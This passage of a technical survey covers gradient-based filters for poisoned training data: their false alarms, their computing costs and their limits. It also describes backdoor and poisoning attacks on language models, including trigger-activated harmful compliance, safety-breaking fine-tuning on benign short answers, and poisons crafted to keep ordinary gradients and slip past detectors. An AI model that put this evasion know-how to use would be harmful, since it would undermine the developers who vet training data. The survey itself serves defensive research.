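where $c$ is the clipping limit and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a limit of 1, a gradient of norm 1 has an effective length of 0.68 and a gradient of norm 10 has one of 0.80. The longer gradient therefore has only about 1.2 times as much influence, instead of ten times. With a very low limit, every example has the same influence.

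On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, clipping each example's gradient raised accuracy from 80.9% to about 83%. Clipping the batch's average gradient instead gave only 81.1%, so most of the benefit came from limiting individual examples. Gollapudi and colleagues also added wrong labels to the training data and found that clipping made the model more robust, because it reduced the influence of hard-to-fit examples. They caution that the pattern is specific to this training method and did not appear with ordinary gradients.

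Reducing the influence of hard examples helps against wrong labels, but it could backfire against poisons that are easy to fit. Suppose the clean examples have gradients of norm 1 and the poisons have gradients of norm 0.1. In ordinary training, each clean example contributes ten times as much to the update as a poison. Clipping at 0.1 makes their contributions equal in size. The handwritten zeros in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment had much smaller gradients than the clean photographs for most of training, so a tight limit could have increased their relative influence.

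## Clean examples with large gradients and the false alarms they cause

A filter that removes examples with large gradients would also delete clean ones, whereas clipping keeps them in the training data and only reduces their influence. The filter could delete many clean examples, because almost anything that makes an example hard to predict, such as a wrong label or an odd camera angle, can also enlarge its gradient.

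### Mislabelled and unusual examples

Self-influence, which adds up an example's squared gradient norms over training, tends to be high for examples unlike any others in the data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the model can lower its loss on such an example only by training on that example. Self-influence therefore tends to be high both for mislabeled pictures and for correctly labeled pictures of unusual subjects.

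Self-influence produced many false alarms even in the CIFAR-10 test by Garima and colleagues, where it found most of the changed labels. The top fifth of the ranking contained 10,000 images, but the researchers had changed only 5,000 labels, so at least half of those images had their original labels. The researchers assume that a person would inspect the list.

The ranking also depends on which checkpoint the developer uses. The top tenth of the ranking contained a larger share of mislabelled deer and frogs with a checkpoint from epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks with one from epoch 150. Garima and colleagues think this is because the model learns different classes at different times.

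Untampered data also contains examples with large gradients. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence, and 16 of the top 20 were mislabelled or ambiguous. All 20 would be false alarms for a poison detector, though deleting the mislabelled examples would do little harm.

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) trained an image generator on 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The zeros had high self-influence, but so did some airplanes with strong contrast or unusual backgrounds. Similar zeros had tiny gradients for most of training in Hammoudeh and Lowd's classifier, possibly because a classifier only has to learn one label for all the zeros, while a generator has to learn to draw them.

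*Make Every Example Count* (2023) uses "outliers" for text examples that are mislabeled, ambiguous or difficult, or from a different source. It notes that self-influence can identify outliers objectively only if the scores are reasonably stable.

Rare examples don't always score high. Garima and colleagues found that self-influence in a model of Californian house prices was high in densely populated areas and low in sparsely populated ones. They consider it reasonable for the model to memorise individual prices where there are many houses, but harmful where there are few.

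*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) studied atypical and mislabelled images separately by building training sets in which 20% of the images were known to be atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels. Adding poisoned examples to such a dataset would be a good way to find out which clean examples a detector mistakes for poisons.

### Large gradients and useful examples

Some examples with large gradients are worth keeping. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to know how much training data a developer could discard without losing accuracy. They scored each example by its expected gradient norm early in training:

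$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t(x,y)\rVert$$

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" scores each training example by its gradient norm, averaged over several training runs from different starting parameters. Leaving an example out of a training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example, and the paper proves that this change is at most a constant times the norm of the omitted example's gradient. Examples with small gradients therefore have little effect on what the model learns from that step. Examples with large gradients may also have little effect, because large gradients can cancel one another.

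The norm of the prediction error takes less compute and worked even better. Paul and colleagues averaged it over ten networks, removed the lowest-scoring examples and trained new networks on the rest. Discarding half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved accuracy, and discarding a quarter of CIFAR-100 lowered it by at most about 1%.

The very highest scores were an exception. In another experiment, Paul and colleagues trained networks on different subsets of CIFAR-10, each containing 40% of the images, with neighbouring scores. Accuracy rose as they chose subsets with higher scores, until they included the highest-scoring images. The best subset left out the top 500 or so, about 1% of the dataset. These images tended to be unrepresentative of their class, show unusual backgrounds or angles, or have doubtful labels. When 10% of the labels were random, the best subset left out more of the highest-scoring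 images.

A filter that deleted only the top 1% might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but a lower threshold would start to remove the examples most useful for training. Leaving out the top images helped less when the networks trained on more of the data, so a developer who deletes only those images probably won't see much improvement.

### Gradient norms before any training

The original version of the paper also reported that gradient norms in untrained networks could identify useful examples, which would let a developer score a dataset without training anything. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, tested this with an updated version of the original code and a separate implementation. In both, scores from untrained networks did no better than random selection, but scores from a little later in training worked.

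The cause was a bug in the software that loaded saved networks. A request for checkpoint 0, the untrained network, made it load the latest checkpoint instead. Paul and colleagues have since withdrawn the result and published a corrected version.

Kirsch also explains what the norm measures in an untrained network. In a linear classifier, the last-layer formula applies directly to the input, so the gradient norm is the error norm times the norm of the input. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the error norm is

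$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$$

for every image, whatever its label. The ranking then depends only on the size of the pixel values. Kirsch found a strong correlation between the two in deeper networks as well. A detector that used this score would be nearly blind to wrong labels.

This problem does not affect filters such as GraCeFul and GradSentry, which compute gradients before fine-tuning but use a language model already trained on other text.

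### Short answers in language-model data

The length of an answer can affect its gradient more than its content does. Developers usually define the loss on an answer as the average loss over its tokens. For an answer with $T$ tokens, the gradient is then

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for token $t$. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, the paper behind the influence method of the same name, suggest thinking of each $g_t$ as a part $c$ that all the tokens in the answer share, plus random variation. If the variation is independent between tokens and has a typical length of $s$, the average gradient has a norm of about

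$$\lVert g\rVert \approx \sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \frac{s^2}{T}}$$

Suppose the shared part of each token's gradient has length 1 and the variation has length 10. A one-token answer has a gradient norm of about 10, and a 100-token answer has one of about 1.4, because averaging over the tokens cancels most of the variation. The short answer's gradient is about seven times as long, so its self-influence is about fifty times as large. Xia and colleagues warn that the variation is not independent across tokens, since the words in an answer are related.

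Long answers may also contain more tokens that contribute little to the gradient. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) gives this as the likely reason for its finding that the gradient norm is roughly proportional to $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. By that rule, a 10-token answer has a gradient norm about three times as large as a 1,000-token answer.

The effect depends on averaging the token losses. If the developer sums them instead, the gradient norm is $T$ times as large. The 100-token answer above would have a norm of about 141, and the filter would tend to flag long answers.

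Xia and colleagues compared ways of selecting training data for three tests of language models. When they ranked examples by the dot product of gradients, which favours large norms, the selected examples averaged only 11 to 20 tokens, compared with 105 for random examples. Models trained on these short examples scored 3 to 4 points lower than models trained on examples chosen by cosine similarity. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, also scale gradients to a common norm to avoid favouring short answers.

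### Ordinary examples that weaken a model's safety

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of ordinary instructions. Of the 100 examples with the highest self-influence, over 90% had exceptionally short answers. In one, the question was which Henry Mancini record won a Grammy in 1961, and the answer was "Moon River".

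The examples looked harmless, but fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on them made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests than fine-tuning on 100 random examples did. Guan and colleagues attribute this to "shallow alignment", an earlier finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. A very short answer consists only of those tokens, so training on it can undo a model's tendency to begin with a refusal.

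Models trained on the short answers gave very short answers to everything, so they were not very useful. Guan and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length and selected another 100 examples. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).

| Data used for fine-tuning | Average harmfulness, Alpaca | Average harmfulness, Dolly |
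|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples with high length-corrected scores | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and a model fine-tuned on openly harmful examples scored 3.55. Three moderation tools classified all 100 selected examples as safe but flagged at least 91 of 100 openly harmful ones.

Whether flagging such examples is a false alarm depends on what the developer wants to find. They are clean because nobody inserted or altered them, so flagging them lowers a poison detector's precision. A developer worried about safety might still want to know about them. An attacker could also collect such examples and submit them as a dataset, which would make them poisons even though their text and gradients were unchanged.

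The harm depends on what else is in the training data. Training on the full datasets, which include the selected examples, made the model only slightly more harmful. Removing 100 of Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples would sacrifice little data, but these results don't show that it would make the model safer. The safety benefit in the SafeTulu experiments came from removing data by similarity to unsafe answers, not by gradient size.

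Someone who has to fine-tune on a suspicious dataset may find it easier to add data than to remove it. In Guan and colleagues' tests, adding as few as five safety examples reduced the harmfulness score.

### A few poisons in a large dataset

False alarms matter more as datasets grow, because the number of poisons an attacker needs may hardly increase. For their gibberish experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. They varied the model size, the amount of clean text (from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens) and the number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500), and trained each combination three times.

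To measure the backdoor, they added the trigger to ordinary text and recorded how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned examples were enough to raise it by more than 200, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

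Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains a million examples, about as many as Tulu 3, and 250 of them are poisons. A detector that catches every poison and flags only 1% of the clean examples would flag about 10,250 examples in total, of which 2.4% are poisons. The table shows how this changes with the size of the dataset and the false-alarm rate.

| Examples in the dataset | Flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | Share that are poisons | Flagged at a 0.01% false-alarm rate | Share that are poisons |
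|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 348 | 72% | 251 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,248 | 20% | 260 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,248 | 2.4% | 350 | 71% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,248 | 0.2% | 1,250 | 20% |

The detector in this table never misses a poisoned example, which makes it better than any norm-based filter described so far. In the million-example dataset, at least half of its alarms would be correct only if it flagged no more than one in 4,000 clean examples.

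Low precision is a serious problem if people have to check the alarms. At one minute each, 10,250 examples would take about 170 hours. A developer who instead deletes every flagged example loses only 1% of the data. That may be acceptable if the deleted examples resemble the rest, but examples with large gradients often don't.

### Adjusting the score

A developer can avoid some false alarms by comparing each example only with others that have the same label. Suppose correctly labelled trucks typically have a gradient norm of 0.1, while cats, which the model finds harder to classify, typically have a norm of 1. Comparing within each class would stop the filter from flagging ordinary cats. It would also help the filter catch a poison labelled as a truck with a norm of 0.8, which is eight times the usual value for trucks but would not stand out in the whole dataset. The filter could still flag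 an unusual photograph of a truck, and the comparison could fail if poisons made up much of the class, as they did in many of the AGPD experiments.

For text, the developer can compare answers of similar length, or multiply each norm by the logarithm of the answer's length, as *In Good GRACEs* does for a different purpose. Both methods correct only the average trend with length. Guan and colleagues' data were all clean, so clean examples still topped their length-corrected ranking.

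Cosine similarity ignores the size of a gradient, but the length of an answer can also affect the gradient's direction. *DeGMatch* (2026) measured how closely the gradients of long reasoning answers aligned with their average. Alignment increased with answer length (rank correlation 0.65) and levelled off for the longest answers.

The formula for averaged token gradients suggests why. In the earlier example, the one-token answer's gradient has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the shared part, compared with 0.7 for the 100-token answer. If many answers have the same shared part, the gradients of long answers will resemble one another, while those of short answers will look isolated. A detector that removes isolated gradients could flag short answers even after scaling every gradient to length one.

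Separate norms for each layer may contain more information than one norm for the whole model. In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a different problem, how to tell whether a language model had seen a text during training. Most single gradient norms helped little, but a classifier that combined norms from all the layers did much better. The classifier was trained on 20,000 texts whose status was known, but a developer looking for an unknown attack has no labelled poisons.

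### The cost to rare groups

A filter's false alarms may fall mainly on people who are already underrepresented in the data. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) examined a model trained on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs. The largest ethnic group, labelled "White", made up 42% of the photographs and had small gradient norms. The smallest, labelled "Others", made up 7% and had larger norms and much lower accuracy. The study was about removing parameters from a model, but a filter that removes examples with large gradients would tend to delete photographs from the smaller group.

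Overall accuracy can hide the harm when false alarms fall disproportionately on a small group. Suppose a filter deletes 10,000 clean examples from a dataset of a million, and 2,000 of them come from a group with only 5,000 examples. The filter has removed 1% of the dataset but 40% of the group.

Paul and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model sometimes has to memorise the only example of its kind to handle similar cases later. They advise caution about removing high-scoring examples without separate validation data. The validation data would need enough examples from each rare group to reveal a loss of accuracy.

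*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) gives some evidence that removing training data need not hurt accuracy much. It trained a network on 80% of ImageNet, selected with three different scores, and compared its accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes with that of a network trained on the full dataset. The accuracies were similar, with a very small drop in the classes that the full-dataset network predicted worst. However, pruning methods of this kind usually discard easy examples, so the result may not apply to a poison filter that discards the hardest ones.

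## The cost of computing gradients for every example

A gradient filter takes computing time and storage, in addition to discarding some clean data. For a model with seven billion parameters, each gradient has seven billion entries and takes up 14 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. Storing one for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, the instruction dataset behind SafeTulu, would take about 13 petabytes.

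A gradient norm is a single number, so the norms of all those gradients would fit in a 4 MB file. A developer can often compute them without forming the gradients themselves. Detectors that compare gradient directions need much more of each gradient, so in practice they use compressed or partial gradients.

### The arithmetic of one pass

*Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the work of training a linear layer into three parts that need equal amounts of arithmetic. The forward pass computes the layer's output. Back-propagation then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that output and uses it to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. Ordinary training already does all three for every example, so scoring a dataset once should take about as much arithmetic as one epoch. This would add about a third to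 the arithmetic of a three-epoch fine-tuning run.

The simplest program, which runs back-propagation on one example at a time, takes much longer than this. Goodfellow points out that it performs very poorly because the hardware is most efficient when it processes many examples in parallel. A program can instead compute all the gradients in a batch at once, but it then needs enough memory to hold them all. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, tried this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. On a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory, neither of the two software packages they tested could handle even a single example.

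Much of the work on this problem comes from research on DP-SGD, which needs the norm of each example's gradient to clip that gradient. Bu and colleagues cite slowdowns of two to nine times for large models with efficient software, and of 1,000 times for a small network with an older package.

### Exact norms without the gradients

The formula for the last layer's gradient, prediction error times features, has a counterpart in every linear layer. Let $a$ be the layer's input and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If the layer processes one input vector per example, then

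$$\nabla_W L = g\,a^{\top}, \qquad \lVert \nabla_W L\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

Back-propagation already computes each layer's input vector and the gradient with respect to its outputs, and Goodfellow's method needs only these two vectors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the method squares and adds 8,192 numbers instead of the 16.8 million entries of the gradient. The squared gradient norms of the layers add up to the squared norm for the whole model, so two layers with norms of 3 and 4 give a model norm of 5. For $m$ examples and $n$ layers of width $p$, the extra work grows as $mnp$, while back-propagation grows as $mnp^2$.

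Language models complicate the calculation because each layer processes every token of the text. An example with $T$ tokens has the gradient $\sum_t g_t a_t^{\top}$. The dot product of two tokens' contributions is the dot product of their inputs times that of their output gradients, so

$$\lVert \nabla_W L\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} (a_t\cdot a_u)(g_t\cdot g_u)$$

Li, Tramèr and colleagues call their clipping method based on this identity ghost clipping, because the per-example gradient never explicitly appears.

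Suppose a text has two tokens, with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) and output gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The first token paired with itself contributes 5 × 4 = 20, and the second contributes 10 × 2 = 20. The two tokens paired with each other contribute 5 × (−2) = −10, and this pair counts twice. The squared norm is therefore 20 + 20 − 20 = 20, and the norm is about 4.5. Forming the gradient gives the same result, since its entries are −1, 3, 3 and 1, and their squares sum to 20. Without the cross terms, the squared norm would be 40 and the norm about 6.3.

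The method stores two $T \times T$ matrices per example, one for each kind of dot product, for a total of $2T^2$ numbers. Forming the gradient of a layer with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs requires storing $pd$ numbers. The table compares the two totals for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer.

| Tokens | Numbers stored, full gradient | Numbers stored, ghost norm | Multiplications, full gradient | Multiplications, ghost norm |
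|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16.8 million | 2.1 million | 17 billion | 9 billion |
| 2,048 | 16.8 million | 8.4 million | 34 billion | 34 billion |
| 8,192 | 16.8 million | 134 million | 137 billion | 550 billion |

The ghost norm needs an eighth of the memory and half the arithmetic at 1,024 tokens, but eight times the memory and four times the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens. It stops saving arithmetic at 2,048 tokens and memory at about 2,900.

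These limits are higher for larger layers. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 131 million weights, so the ghost norm saves memory there for texts of up to about 8,100 tokens. Bu and colleagues therefore choose a method for each layer, using the ghost norm only where $2T^2 < pd$. The choice matters most for image networks, where $T$ is the number of positions in a layer's grid. For an 18-layer network and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, using ghost norms in every layer would require storing 399 million numbers, and using full gradients would require 11.5 million. Choosing the method that stores fewer numbers in each layer reduces the total to 1.0 million.

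Detection needs only the norm of each example's gradient, but clipping must also scale the gradient. The program can't do that until it knows the norm, so ghost clipping runs back-propagation twice. Bu and colleagues avoid the second run by reusing the output gradients from the first. By their count of operations, DP-SGD with this method should take 3% longer than ordinary training on GPT-2. In practice, it ran at 83% of the ordinary speed, so it took about 20% longer, mainly because of how the software intercepts the intermediate results.

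A detector that uses only gradient norms could skip computing the weight gradients themselves, which takes a third of the arithmetic in training. For short texts, a scoring pass would then take about two thirds of the arithmetic of a training epoch.

#### Norms during ordinary training

*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) describes another exact method, which suits long texts better. While computing a layer's total gradient, the program forms each example's gradient, records its norm, and then adds the gradients up. The extra arithmetic doesn't grow with the length of the text. However, the program has to move large intermediate results in and out of memory, so the method uses more resources than ghost norms for large models and short texts.

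Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and have few parameters. Gray and colleagues also wrote a program that computes per-example gradient norms for these layers during back-propagation, and it ran as fast as the standard software.

They needed to know how much gradients vary between examples so that they could choose batch sizes. In a language model with 111 million parameters, the variation in the normalisation layers predicted the variation in the whole model well. A poison detector that used only those layers would need each example's norm there to predict its norm in the whole model, which this result doesn't show. Hammoudeh and Lowd's finding that different triggers affect different layers is a reason to test this first.

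### Why directions cost more

The ghost-norm identity also works for two different examples. If the second has inputs $a'_u$ and output gradients $g'_u$, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{u} (a_t\cdot a'_u)(g_t\cdot g'_u)$$

Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the exact cosine similarity, again without forming either gradient. But the program has to store one example's inputs and output gradients until it processes the other example. For a 1,024-token text and the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, these total 8.4 million numbers, half as many as in the gradient.

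Comparing every pair of examples is also impractical for large datasets. Tulu 3, for example, has about 441 billion pairs. A developer can instead compare each gradient with a small set of reference gradients, but still needs a shorter description of each gradient.

### Approximations and what they lose

#### The last layer

EPIC replaces the full gradient with the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. In an 18-layer image network, this smaller gradient has 512 entries, while the full gradient has about 11 million. Calculating it takes only slightly more computation than calculating the loss. Yang and colleagues justify the shortcut with the result from *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that this vector captures most of the variation in gradient norms.

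The vector $W^{\top}(p-y)$ captures less of the variation in direction because, at a given point in training, it depends only on the example's label and the model's predicted probabilities. Two dog photographs to which the model gives identical probabilities have the same vector, even if their features are completely different and their full gradients therefore point in different directions.

#### Selected layers

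A filter can also compute true parameter gradients for only some layers. Layers near the output require the least computation because back-propagation starts there and can stop once it reaches the earliest selected layer. The forward pass still has to run through the whole model.

Reddy and colleagues used this approach in SimpleLoRIF, the method behind SafeTulu. If the forward pass through a model with 28 blocks of layers takes 1 unit of compute and full back-propagation takes 2, stopping after the last four blocks would reduce back-propagation to about 0.3 and the total from 3 to 1.3. Stopping early also frees memory, which allows larger batches. Reddy and colleagues report a speedup of about 92%.

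To choose the number of blocks, they tested how well gradient similarity predicted which mathematics questions a model would start answering correctly after training. Two blocks gave a ROC-AUC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight added little. The test included no poisoned data, and the best number could differ for a backdoor that mainly affects the first layers.

#### Random projection

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter vector. This vector keeps information from every entry of the gradient but mixes the entries together. Dot products between projected vectors equal those between the full gradients on average, with random errors that shrink as the projected vectors get longer.

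For a large layer, the random table itself is a problem. Reducing the 16.8 million entries of the 4,096 by 4,096 gradient to 1,024 would take a table of 17 billion numbers. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, build on an earlier method, LoGRA, that avoids this by projecting the layer's inputs and output gradients separately:

$$\tilde G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_{\text{out}}^{\top} g_t)(P_{\text{in}}^{\top} a_t)^{\top}$$

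If each random table $P$ reduces 4,096 numbers to 32, the result is a 32 by 32 grid with 1,024 entries. The two tables together contain only about 262,000 numbers, and the program never forms the full gradient.

#### Low-rank storage

LoRIF compresses the grid further. It approximates $\tilde G$ by its strongest component, $uv^{\top}$, and stores the two vectors, which together have 64 entries instead of 1,024. The dot product of two compressed gradients is then $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$. LoRIF can keep more components, but Li, Le and colleagues found that a larger grid was a better use of extra storage. Quadrupling the number of entries in the grid only doubles the storage, and it improved the scores more than keeping four times as many components, which quadruples the storage. They judged the scores by how well they predicted the behaviour of models retrained on parts of the data.

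How much the compression loses depends on the gradient. With a single token, $\tilde G$ has only one component, so this step loses nothing. The two-token gradient from the earlier example has two components of equal strength, so keeping only one would discard half of the squared norm.

*GradSentry* would not work on gradients stored as a single component, because it scores an example by how evenly its gradient is spread over its components. Every such gradient would get the lowest possible score, whether or not the example was poisoned. A developer therefore has to choose the detector before compressing the gradients.

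The savings are large when a developer makes many comparisons. In one test with about 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. Keeping one component reduced the total to 11 seconds, and a faster correction for the curvature of the loss reduced it to 7 seconds. Both methods use this kind of correction to estimate influence more accurately. SimpleLoRIF omits it because it only ranks examples.

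#### A few checkpoints

The approximations described so far reduce the work at one setting of the parameters. Methods such as TracIn score examples at several checkpoints. Each checkpoint requires another pass over the data and a saved copy of the model, which takes 14 GB for seven billion parameters, so using fewer checkpoints saves work.

Computing gradients only at checkpoints saves time but can miss a lot of what happens between them, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's handwritten zeros showed. Using more checkpoints reduces this risk, but the computation grows quickly. f-INE, the method used to look for subtly negative answers about Joe Biden, used 100 checkpoints on about 1,000 examples. SimpleLoRIF takes about an hour for one pass over Tulu 3, so 100 passes would take more than four days.

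### Running times before fine-tuning

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a seven-billion-parameter model. It needs only the output layer's gradient, scores each example once, and can discard the gradient right after scoring. The table compares its total filtering time for the rare-word attack on Llama-2-7B with those of GraCeFul and CUBE, which cluster the examples.

| Dataset | Examples | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
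|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 99 seconds | 194 seconds | 257 seconds |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 145 seconds | 262 seconds | 369 seconds |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 190 seconds | 306 seconds | 964 seconds |
| NQ | 5,000 | 147 seconds | 402 seconds | 679 seconds |

All of these times are short compared with the work of preparing a dataset, but the methods scale differently. GradSentry's time grows in proportion to the number of examples. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, it would take between 5 and 13 hours to process Tulu 3, or longer if Tulu 3's examples are longer than these questions and answers. GraCeFul must store a reduced gradient of about two million numbers for every example until it clusters them. For Tulu 3, these gradients would take up nearly 8 terabytes as 32-bit numbers, and the time and memory for clustering can grow with the square of the number of examples.

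Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to compute compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about 31 milliseconds of GPU time per example. This is close to GradSentry's speed, although GradSentry's model was more than ten times as large. The comparison is rough because the examples differ in length and SimpleLoRIF back-propagates through four blocks. The 43,469 unsafe answers used as references would add about three minutes at the same rate.

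Much of the saving came from using a small model. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, so each uncompressed gradient would have taken 1.2 GB in 16-bit numbers, and the full set would have taken more than a petabyte. If SimpleLoRIF stores 64 numbers for each of seven linear layers in four blocks, the compressed set takes about 7 GB in 32-bit numbers.

Li, Le and colleagues applied LoRIF at a larger scale, to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and could reuse the stored gradients for new queries. They wanted to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, so their result shows that the computation is feasible at this scale but not how many poisons it would find.

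### Repeated scoring during training

EPIC has to repeat its calculations because the gradients change as the model learns. Yang and colleagues ran it every 2 epochs when training for 40 epochs and every 10 epochs when training for 200, using the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and one A40 GPU.

| Defence | 40 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 78 minutes |
| EPIC, 10% of the data as medoids | 22 minutes | 110 minutes |
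| EPIC, 20% of the data as medoids | 19 minutes | 95 minutes |
| EPIC, 30% of the data as medoids | 17 minutes | 88 minutes |

EPIC increased training time by between 13% and 47%, though Yang and colleagues describe it as adding nearly no extra time. The settings with more medoids finished sooner but gave less accurate models, probably because they dropped more images from training. Even the slowest setting was much faster than two older filters, which took 153 and 202 minutes in the longer run.

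These figures are for small images and a method that uses only 512 numbers per example. They don't show that comparing full gradients throughout the training of a large model would be practical.

### Per-example gradients in pretraining

Computing per-example gradient norms throughout pretraining is possible, at least for a model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model of that size trained from the start with DP-SGD, which measures and clips the gradient of each example in the batch at every training step. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way.

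The training run used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and took 100,000 steps, averaging 517,989 examples per step. Each example was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each chip processed four examples in parallel and repeated this 64 times before each parameter update. In total, the program clipped about 52 billion per-example gradients.

Sinha and colleagues report that the random sampling of batches, which the privacy guarantee requires, added little overhead. They don't say how much clipping slowed training. The short sequences reduced the computation and allowed the large batches that private training needs. The whole model also fitted on each chip. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a single gradient would take up 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a chip could not form four at once. Ghost norms might still work, because most layers in such a model are large compared with 1,024 tokens.

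Private training also made the model worse. *VaultGemma* compares the model's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that the model stated fewer accurate facts than other Gemma models. A developer looking for poisons could avoid this decline by recording the norms without clipping the gradients or adding noise. At four bytes each, 52 billion norms would take about 200 GB, which is little for a project of this size.

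Those norms would be harder to interpret than the ones from a fine-tuning dataset. The program packed documents into fixed-length sequences to make training efficient, so one sequence could contain several documents or only part of one. If a poisoned document shared its sequence with clean text, the recorded norm would be that of their combined gradient. The parameters also change between batches, so a norm from an early step isn't comparable with one from a late step. It would be fairer to compare norms among the half a million examples within each batch.

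Storing gradient directions would take far more space than storing norms. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. In the compressed format used for the SimpleLoRIF estimate, one gradient per sequence would take about 90 terabytes. At SimpleLoRIF's speed, computing these gradients once would take roughly 110,000 GPU-hours, assuming each sequence took as long as an average Tulu example. A large laboratory could run one such pass, but repeating it at ten checkpoints would take more than a million GPU-hours.

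Even a single pass needs a suitable model to compute the gradients. The developer already has a trained model before fine-tuning, but before pretraining the parameters are random, and Kirsch's results suggest that gradient norms would then reveal little about whether an example is unusual. The developer could use a smaller, already trained model, as Reddy and colleagues did, but the evidence for that approach comes from instruction data used for fine-tuning. The GradSentry experiments also covered only fine-tuning, and the paper leaves pretraining to further research.

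## Tests against attackers who keep their gradients ordinary

Researchers designed most of the attacks described so far without a gradient detector in mind. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the poisons to get past it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, argue that such attackers can often defeat filters by making poisons that score low on whatever measure of abnormality the filter uses. Gradient norms, cosine similarities and entropy scores are all such measures.

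A poisoned example has to change the model as well as evade detection, and one with an ordinary gradient may not change the model enough. A detector can therefore be useful even if an attacker can evade it, provided that evading it makes the attack much weaker or harder to carry out.

Researchers seldom test defences against attackers who keep their gradients ordinary. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found almost no tests against an attacker who knew about the defence. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few were tested against clean-label attacks. When Abad and colleagues retested a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than their developers had reported. The review covers all kinds of backdoor defences, so it doesn't show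 how gradient-based ones compare with the rest.

### What an ordinary gradient costs the attacker

The earlier cancellation bound, with the poisons' alignment written out, shows how an attacker can make up for shorter gradients. If $k$ poisons each have gradient norm $n$ and cosine similarity $c$ with the attacker's chosen direction, the attack needs

$$k \cdot n \cdot c \;\ge\; R$$

where $R$ is the clean data's resistance, the size of their combined push the other way. An attacker who reduces $n$ has to increase $k$, increase $c$ or find a direction in which $R$ is smaller.

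In the hypothetical attack below, the clean examples have a typical gradient norm of 1, so poisons with a norm of 4 might stand out.

| Attacker's choice | Poisons | Gradient norm | Cosine similarity | Combined push | Push needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradients | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary gradients, nothing else changed | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Ordinary gradients, more poisons | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
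| Ordinary gradients, perfect alignment | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
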